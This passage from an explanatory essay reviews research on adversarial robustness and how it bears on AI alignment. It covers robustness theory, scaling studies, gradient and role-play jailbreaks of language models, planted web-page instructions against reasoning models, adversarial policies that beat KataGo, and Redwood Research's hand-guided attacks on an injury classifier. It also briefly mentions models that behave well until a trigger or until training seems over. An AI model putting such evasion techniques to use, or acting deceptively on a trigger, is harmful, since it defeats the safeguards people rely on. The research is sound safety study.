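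This view is only a partial answer to FAR AI's argument about helper models, because that argument depends on what training rewards, not on the finished system's goals. It also leaves Christiano's worry about malign failure mostly unanswered. An agent with good values has a reason to avoid inputs that would corrupt it, but a model that behaves well only until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 has no reason to avoid them and might even look for them.

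## Whether more data and larger models remove adversarial examples

In 2018 Christiano expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, while Yudkowsky expected that no obtainable amount of computing power would remove the errors. If adversarial examples disappear as models and datasets grow, the pessimistic argument loses one of its steps. Theorists began to study this question the same year, and researchers later measured how robustness changes with model and dataset size.

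### Why robustness may need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) started from an odd result on CIFAR-10. Under attack, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled almost all of its training photographs but only 47% of new ones. It correctly labelled about 87% of unaltered new photographs. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on its training images, so perhaps there were too few of them.

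They then proved that such a gap can be unavoidable, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a list of d numbers. The average of one class is the negative of the other's, with entries about 1 in size, and every number also contains random noise. If the list has 150,528 numbers, as many as an ImageNet picture, one training example is enough for 99% accuracy even when the noise has a standard deviation of 12. Robustness requires many more training examples.

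1. The one-example classifier uses that example as its list of weights. Each weight is therefore a true value of about 1 plus noise of about 12.
2. On an ordinary new example, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the example. The products mostly cancel, and the true part decides the answer.
3. An attacker who knows the weights pushes every value against its weight. These pushes all add up, so the attacker exploits the noise in the weights as well as the true part.
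4. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n. Reducing it from 12 to 1 takes 144 examples.

In general, resisting L∞ changes of size ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer. However, the result depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, where every value is 1 or −1, a classifier needs only one example to become robust if it first rounds each value back to 1 or −1. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may be why researchers made digit classifiers robust long before photograph classifiers.

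The extra examples don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into how often it mislabels unaltered images and how often an attack changes its answer. Trainers can reduce the second part without knowing the correct labels. This makes the shortage of training data much less serious, since unlabelled and computer-generated pictures are easy to get, and later record-setting models used millions of them.

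### A trade-off that data cannot remove

More data helps only if a classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a problem for which no such classifier exists. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only weakly correlated with it.

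Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of the average, making the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time.

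A better classifier cannot avoid this, because after the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can get the attacked example right only by getting the ordinary one wrong. Examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so each percentage point of ordinary accuracy that a classifier gives up can add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both, and unlimited data would not change any of these figures.

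The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that real networks use weak features that people cannot see. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce and lowered it when they were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. But on CIFAR-10, the best robust models now do better than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network on both altered and unaltered images. If a strict trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy exists for photographs, researchers had not reached its limit in 2017 and may not have reached it yet.

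### Errors close to every point

High-dimensional geometry gives another reason to expect adversarial examples. It comes from the concentric-spheres experiment that Davis used to illustrate Yudkowsky's argument, which Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*. They proved that if a classifier of any design mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

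Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. To double that distance, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000.

The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. The best way to keep errors far from most points is to collect them in a single cap around one pole. Even then, a cap that covers 1% of the surface stretches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

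Several quite different networks came close to this limit, so they were about as robust as their error rates allowed. One made no errors on 20 million random points, yet the average distance from a point to the nearest error was only 0.18. In this problem, a network can become much more robust only by making almost no errors.

With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, the network with the ellipsoid boundary learned a perfect solution. With a million points it did not, and it lost a perfect solution that the researchers had given it. As training continued from that solution, the network's average loss fell, but it had adversarial examples again within 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that needs far less data. It groups points by their distances from one another and gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest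 number of them.

The limit does not explain the failures on real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3. The limit therefore allows digit classifiers to be far more robust without becoming more accurate.

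### How many parameters smooth fitting needs

Network size may matter as much as data. Classical theory suggests that a model needs about n parameters to fit n examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the dimension of the data. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If a network outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, an attacker has to move an image by at least 1/L to bring its output from 1 to zero. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they showed that a model with p parameters must have

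L ≥ √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, whose values cannot be enormous. Second, the labels must be partly random, and the model must fit them more closely than it could without fitting some of that randomness. Third, the data must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of the data, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.

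1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because it is nearly constant on the data, it can match n random labels only by luck, with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another.
3. The chance that any of them fits is at most the product of these two numbers. This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

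MNIST has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each. A model with 60,000 parameters might fit them, but its Lipschitz constant L would be at least √784, or 28. Lowering that bound to 1 would take 60,000 × 784 parameters, or about 47 million. This is probably an overestimate, because digits do not vary freely in all 784 directions. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, which gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The guess was roughly right: in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

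For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, n × d is 2.8 trillion. Bubeck and Sellke supposed that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of values, and suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. This would support the hope that larger models will remove adversarial examples, but they called it highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the assumed effective dimension. They also cited an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40, which would require just 560 million parameters, and some robust networks already had that many.

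The law gives a minimum size, but exceeding it does not guarantee that a model will be robust. The law may also be weaker for realistic data. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about n parameters may be enough when the data do not satisfy isoperimetry. However, *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the law to loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

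### Scaling up on images

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and varied the quality of the pictures. For pictures of perfect quality, their formula for the loss under attack simplifies to

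L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

Robustness had been limited partly by wasted computing, because the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, was about one percentage point more robust. Training with more computing produced a record accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, and 93.68% on unaltered images.

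However, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Reaching that level, even on images of 32 by 32 pixels, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as the paper's best model used. By the paper's estimate, 25,000 of the fastest chips then available would need 3,000 years to do this. A million such chips would still need 75 years.

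An extrapolation over nine powers of ten is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but the estimate does show that scaling up the 2024 method cannot realistically close the gap. Scale has helped more visibly on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) cites a model with about a billion parameters, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It scored 71% under AutoAttack at the usual limit, about nine points more than the best ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey. It also scored 83.9% on unaltered images, so its designers had not sacrificed ordinary accuracy for robustness.

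### The standard that people set

Some of the 10% gap between the predicted ceiling of 90% and perfect accuracy comes from the test rather than from a permanent defect in the networks. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team tried to label those altered images, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. If people labeled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

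The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly matched their labels. In about two fifths of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. When the team removed the 727 images, the model's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

This study had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project, and the attack had targeted the network rather than them. But other research, such as Gaziv and colleagues' work on "wormholes", also finds that some adversarial examples fool both networks and people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that attacks on ordinary networks fool people only when they have little time to look, while attacks on robust networks can mislead them even with extra time.

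A reasonable standard for a classifier is therefore to be right whenever people can still see the correct answer, rather than to score 100%. The best model was about 17 points short of that standard and 26 points short of 100%.

### The dimension of a class

A 2026 study offers a geometric account of why scale has not closed this gap. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, considered all the images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. (Fort had earlier helped to design the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.) To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio

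(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If ten directions vary equally and the rest do not vary at all, the ratio is 10.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The images that an ordinary network assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of that class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The set of images the network classifies as cats therefore extends in almost every direction, and any picture of a dog lies close to some part of it. CLIP, a model trained on a vast collection of captioned images, had the same problem, and its results for a meaningless string of letters were much like those for "a photo of a bedroom".

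Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes of lower dimension, but the classes of the most robust networks still averaged about 250 dimensions. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, some samples looked like a real horse, dog or deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues concluded that nobody will solve adversarial examples without bringing these dimensions close to human ones. They called the problem a warm-up for alignment and warned that alignment may be harder, because it requires good behaviour over an exponentially large space of images and text.

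The correlation is clear, but the explanation may be partly circular. Every sample begins as noise, which varies in nearly all directions. If a network is easy to fool, a slight change to the noise is enough to fool it, so the sample remains mostly noise and its measured dimension is high. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes the photographs in a dataset rather than everything a person would call a cat. People still recognise a cat after a slight change to any pixel, so the set of images they call cats also extends at least a little way in every direction. The experiments did not test the analogy to alignment. A system can also behave acceptably on most strange inputs by doing nothing, which these classifiers could not do.

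### Larger language models

Language models are far larger than any robust image classifier, so they are a better test of whether size alone makes a model robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study, by a FAR AI team that included Adam Gleave. The team turned models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers, for example to detect spam. Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses the gradient to improve them one at a time.

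Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack almost always fooled the smallest model but fooled the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each example took more computation to process. Larger models also better resisted an attack that inserted its tokens slightly before the end of the text. When the tokens came at the beginning, training against the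 original attack did not reliably protect any model.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing needed for attack and defence. At each model size, when the defender doubled the computing used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computing. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their data and found that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. By this estimate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defensive training. The computing needed for the original training grows faster than that, so defensive training becomes smaller relative to it. The estimate is for one family of classifiers against a known attack.

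Other results from 2026 are less encouraging:

- Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computing needed to make chat models answer half of a set of harmful requests. Between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, the cost of a gradient attack rose 20-fold, but the cost of simple tricks such as role-play rose only 2.8-fold. Most of the 20-fold rise is probably just the cost of running a model 14 times larger. Within ten attempts, the simple tricks still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model.
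- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle one was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as the models grew. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were harder to overoptimise, but that seems not to protect them against deliberate attacks.

### Longer reasoning

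Developers can also use more computing by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In an OpenAI study, Zaremba and colleagues tested this on the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker used text to try to make it answer 42. In another, it read a web page with planted instructions.

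As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. Forty human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to break the models at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning does not require developers to know the attack in advance, and it usually improves ordinary performance.

Longer reasoning helped most clearly where the rules were unambiguous. It made little difference when attackers wanted harmful information, because they could usually find a wording that did not clearly break the rules. The researchers compared the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix a law full of loopholes. Attackers who could directly optimise the model's internal representation of the text also succeeded almost every time if the researchers put no limits on them. Another attack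 caused the model to reason less.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust too, but that it makes models less robust if attackers can see the reasoning. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), longer reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already fairly robust, for instance through adversarial training. It is therefore better seen as a supplement to robust training than as a replacement for it.

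### How the 2018 predictions have fared

Christiano's narrower prediction, that a robust classifier needs a larger network and more data than an ordinary one, has held up well. Theory supports it in simplified problems, and the most robust image models needed both. His broader prediction, that adversarial training would work with a large enough network and enough data, is still open. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has kept rising and is projected to level off close to human performance, but the compute projected to reach that level is impractically large.

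Yudkowsky's forecast about training methods has held true too. Companies are now trying to build general AI with machine learning, and no competitive method avoids squiggles. Robust image models still take more computing power to train and make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and making language models larger does not by itself make them reliably robust. His claim about obtainable computing power is also correct so far, at least for current methods of adversarial training. But people make some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 too, so those errors are not squiggles.

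Most of the evidence suggests that robustness is possible but takes very large resources. This supports Yudkowsky on timing, which matters most to the pessimistic argument. It does not show that the errors are permanent. The scaling law for images assumes a fixed training method, and both the spheres problem and longer reasoning show that changing the method can achieve what scale alone does not.

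## Whether superhuman skill brings robustness

An image classifier that mislabels a slightly altered photo of a panda lacks a skill that almost every person has. FAR AI conceded that most known adversarial examples seem to come from such basic misunderstandings, so a system better than people at its task might avoid mistakes that people find obvious. The main test of this idea is the board game Go, where programs have outplayed the best humans for about a decade.

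In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its last liberty, an empty point next to the group. Strong programs combine a neural network with a look-ahead search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, is superhuman with about 64 or more visits per move.

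### Why Go looked like a hard target

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, chose Go partly because it seemed unfavourable to an attacker. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change any pixel. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, which resembles adversarial training because each copy was trying to beat the other. In a zero-sum game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Look-ahead search should also expose some of the network's mistakes before the program moves.

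Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, added that Go lacks the built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues described, because perfect play is both the most accurate and the hardest to exploit.

Game theorists measure a program's distance from that ideal by its exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over b of u(b, π) − v

Here u(b, π) is the average result of opponent b against program π, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and v is the average result when both sides play perfectly. If the players alternate colours, v is 0. Nobody can compute the maximum for a game as large as Go, but any opponent gives a lower bound. For example, if an opponent wins 90% of its games against π, exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

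In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues tested how easily two Go programs could be exploited. They had trained both using the published method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system. The stronger program won about 77% of its games against the weaker one. But an opponent trained to exploit the stronger program won about 40% of the time, compared with 20% against the weaker one, so the better player looked easier to exploit.

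Both figures turned out to be far too low. The opponent did much better when it trained in stages, starting against a program that barely searched and finishing against one that ran 800 simulations per move. Its win rate reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues took the 90% to be its win rate against a program without search, and 65% to be its rate against one running 800 simulations. They also inferred that these programs were much weaker than the real AlphaZero, so a superhuman program might still resist such an opponent.

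### Two attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it.

1. The adversary's network starts with random settings, because copying KataGo's would mostly produce another ordinary Go player.
2. It plays many games against the frozen copy and learns only from its own moves.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can submit any position to that network but cannot see the parameters.
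4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo, or one that searches more.

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, described an adversary that claimed a corner and scattered weak stones across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the usual rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 54% when KataGo searched with 64 visits. It had trained for 0.3% as many steps as KataGo. But it did badly against 128 visits or more, and it depended on the scoring rules, since human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones at the end. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped the attack completely.

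Later versions of the paper, retitled *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report a much stronger adversary, trained against the patched program. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on a single graphics chip), about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go.

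### The error about rings

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the second attack. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often corrects this only one move before the ring is captured.

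David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and cannot tell when the count has gone round a ring. A ring with four liberties, counted three times, would look as safe as a group with twelve. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal calculations for a position containing a ring and for the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The calculations were similar until the 26th layer, where a few components differed sharply. This shows roughly where the network treats rings differently, but doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

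Searching more has limited benefit because the search relies on the same network that makes the error. If the search tried ten moves at every turn, ten million visits would cover every continuation only seven moves deep. Real searches look further by concentrating on moves that the network rates highly, which helps little when those ratings are wrong.

Other Go programs make the same error. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used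 the strategy against several more programs.

### Three defences

Wang and colleagues had attacked a program that nobody had designed to be robust. Tseng and colleagues, an overlapping team at FAR AI, tested whether three natural defences would help. They wanted a program that makes no game-losing blunder that a person would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute cannot reliably beat. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

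| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
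| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its practice games from hand-picked positions involving rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped beating KataGo when the program used search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with rings in a slightly different place. In February 2024, Wu added positions from two of Tseng and colleagues' attacks, and Tseng's team then trained another adversary that beat the updated program.

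One of those attacks did not use rings. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and then needed to capture one in return, but that move would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, with KataGo playing 18% of its games against the latest adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but was still vulnerable to the last one, which had taken 26% as much computing to train as the defended program. A separate adversary needed less than 5% as much but won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make low-compute attacks harder. To a person, the new rings looked like minor variations and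 were no harder to handle.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. This tested Wu's suggestion that KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, led it to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. They estimated that the transformer reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost to rings, and even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

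Convolution was therefore not the cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's 2024 summary of the work, had also suspected convolution but gave up the idea, and now thought the attacks might keep the collapse too many moves away for the network to detect. Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to exploit it.

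### Later programs and other games

KataGo's developers announced a "very strong large model" in its update log in April 2026 and have since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. Neither announcement mentions a test against trained adversaries, and the failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

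Self-play has similar weaknesses in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exploitability in a two-player fighting game by freezing one trained agent and training another to beat it. Against an agent trained with a simple method in which both players learn independently, the new agent won 96% of fights on one side of the screen and 91% on the other. Methods that train against a varied population of opponents generally produced more robust agents. Human players could still win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well. These agents were not superhuman, though, so they are weaker evidence than KataGo about the effect of skill.

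Some developers aim directly for an equilibrium instead. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro sometimes loses in two moves to one opening. This does not make it exploitable, because exploitability depends on the average result, and good play with hidden information involves gambles that sometimes fail. Only a determined attack would show how close Obscuro comes to an equilibrium.

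Wang and colleagues suggested counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for approximating equilibria, as a possible remedy in Go, but a result from poker gives reason for caution. Slumbot, a strong poker program, uses this method, yet Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won about 1.26 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. A player who folded every hand would lose only about 0.75 big blinds per hand.

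### One missing skill or many

Soon after the ring attack became known, a commenter in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* set out two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have a "huge field of miscalibrations", so that a new adversary could always find another.

Several facts suggest that KataGo's weakness is a limited gap. Rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play provides little practice with them. KataGo's developers have largely fixed other known weaknesses, such as misjudging long chases across the board, by adding special-purpose code or training positions. Most of the attacks that worked after the defences were added were still ring attacks, and they took more compute than before. Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that reaching a 90% win rate against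 the retrained KataGo would take about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. They thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical.

But if KataGo lacks only one skill, that skill has been surprisingly hard to teach it. An amateur can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, while KataGo learned each variant it practised and still failed on the next. The passing trick and the two-stone trick don't involve rings. Wang and colleagues built another problem position by hand, in which Black can always win by reconnecting whichever of its groups White tries to separate. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

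The evidence therefore rules out the hope that enough skill brings robustness without further work, but it does not show that robustness in Go is unattainable. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so finding attacks with less computing would allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues also recommended training against varied populations of opponents, which nobody seems to have tried on a Go program of KataGo's strength. The more worrying result for alignment is that an attacker weaker than an amateur beat KataGo. This supports FAR AI's point that a main system might learn to exploit its helper early.

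The comparison with people is not quite fair, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human professional. A professional who lost to the same trick twice would watch for it, but KataGo's network stays the same from game to game. Tseng and colleagues suggested updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. That could protect a program that people can only play online, but not one that an attacker has already downloaded.

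## Whether catastrophic failures alone can be trained out

A Go program has to answer every legal sequence of moves well, and an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. Preventing a catastrophe only requires a system to avoid a small class of very bad outputs. Christiano hoped that this narrower requirement was easy enough to meet on every input. A premise of the pessimistic argument is that it is not much easier than robustness in general. Christiano proposed an experiment on this question, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, published it in 2022.

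### Stories without injuries

Ziegler and colleagues chose a task that small models could attempt and untrained people could judge. The system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The new sentence failed if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an existing injury was worse than the story had suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or bruise, and illness and death counted too. People had to check the sentences because no program could apply this rule.

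A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on fan fiction, proposed each sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the sentence described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried again, up to 100 times.

The team set the threshold as low as it could without making the stories noticeably worse. The system kept a sentence only if the classifier put the chance of an injury below about 0.2%. At this setting the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but that did little damage because a story can continue in many ways and the language model could generate another sentence.

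The team then collected passages that got past the classifier and trained it on them, in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit any passage that described an injury but scored below 5%.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, reworded these passages. People checked whether the rewordings that got past the classifier still described an injury.
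3. Contractors edited passages that already described an injury, with the help of two tools. One highlighted the words that most affected the score, and the other listed plausible replacements for a word, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

The tools let a person carry out a version of a gradient attack by hand, with the person's judgement replacing the limit ε. The team could not fully automate the attack because that would have required a model to determine whether an altered passage still described an injury, and a model that could do this reliably would itself have been a better classifier.

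### What the training changed

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tools | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tools | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary sentences, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failures of the whole system | 1 in 33,000 sentences | 1 in 45,000 sentences |
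| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often people preferred filtered to unfiltered sentences | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Failures took about twice as long to find after the training. Those that contractors found also seemed somewhat less blatant, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. The quality of the stories did not change.

The training had no measurable effect on ordinary sentences. The team labelled about 100,000 of them, but two missed injuries are too few to support a comparison. A classifier that misses two injuries in one sample could easily average anywhere from 0.25 to 7 misses across samples of that size, so the training might have halved or doubled the failure rate without anyone noticing.

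Most of the reliability came from the filter's strict threshold. Without a filter, the language model described an injury in about 1 sentence in 40. The strict threshold reduced this to about 1 in 33,000 before any adversarial training. Other tasks may not allow such a strict threshold. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Daniel Filan pointed out that winning at Go requires much more exact choices than continuing a story. Ziegler, who led the project, guessed that an equally cautious filter would noticeably reduce quality on such a task.

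### Rare failures that are easy to find

The system fails once in 45,000 sentences, so someone who read its output at ten seconds a sentence would need about 125 hours, on average, to come across a failure. A contractor can find one in 26 minutes, because the contractor can choose any passage and see which changes help. The failure rate doesn't reflect this kind of search, since it is weighted by how often each passage occurs.

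Suppose a passage about a stabbing scores 90% and the contractor has to bring it below 0.18%. The classifier's estimated odds of an injury must fall from 9 to about 0.0018, a factor of 5,000. If the tool can find a replacement word that halves the odds each time, 13 replacements are enough. Thirteen random replacements would almost never work, because most would leave the odds about the same, raise them, or remove the injury from the passage.

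The language model might almost never write a passage made this way, in which case the passage adds almost nothing to the failure rate. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, gives an example that took about 40 minutes to construct with the tools. In it, a man snaps a string of odd phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying, then his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

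Ziegler thought both measures matter for alignment. The time an adversary needs matters more for a model that waits for a sign that training is over, while the ordinary failure rate matters more for a model that misbehaves rarely and at random.

### The team's second account

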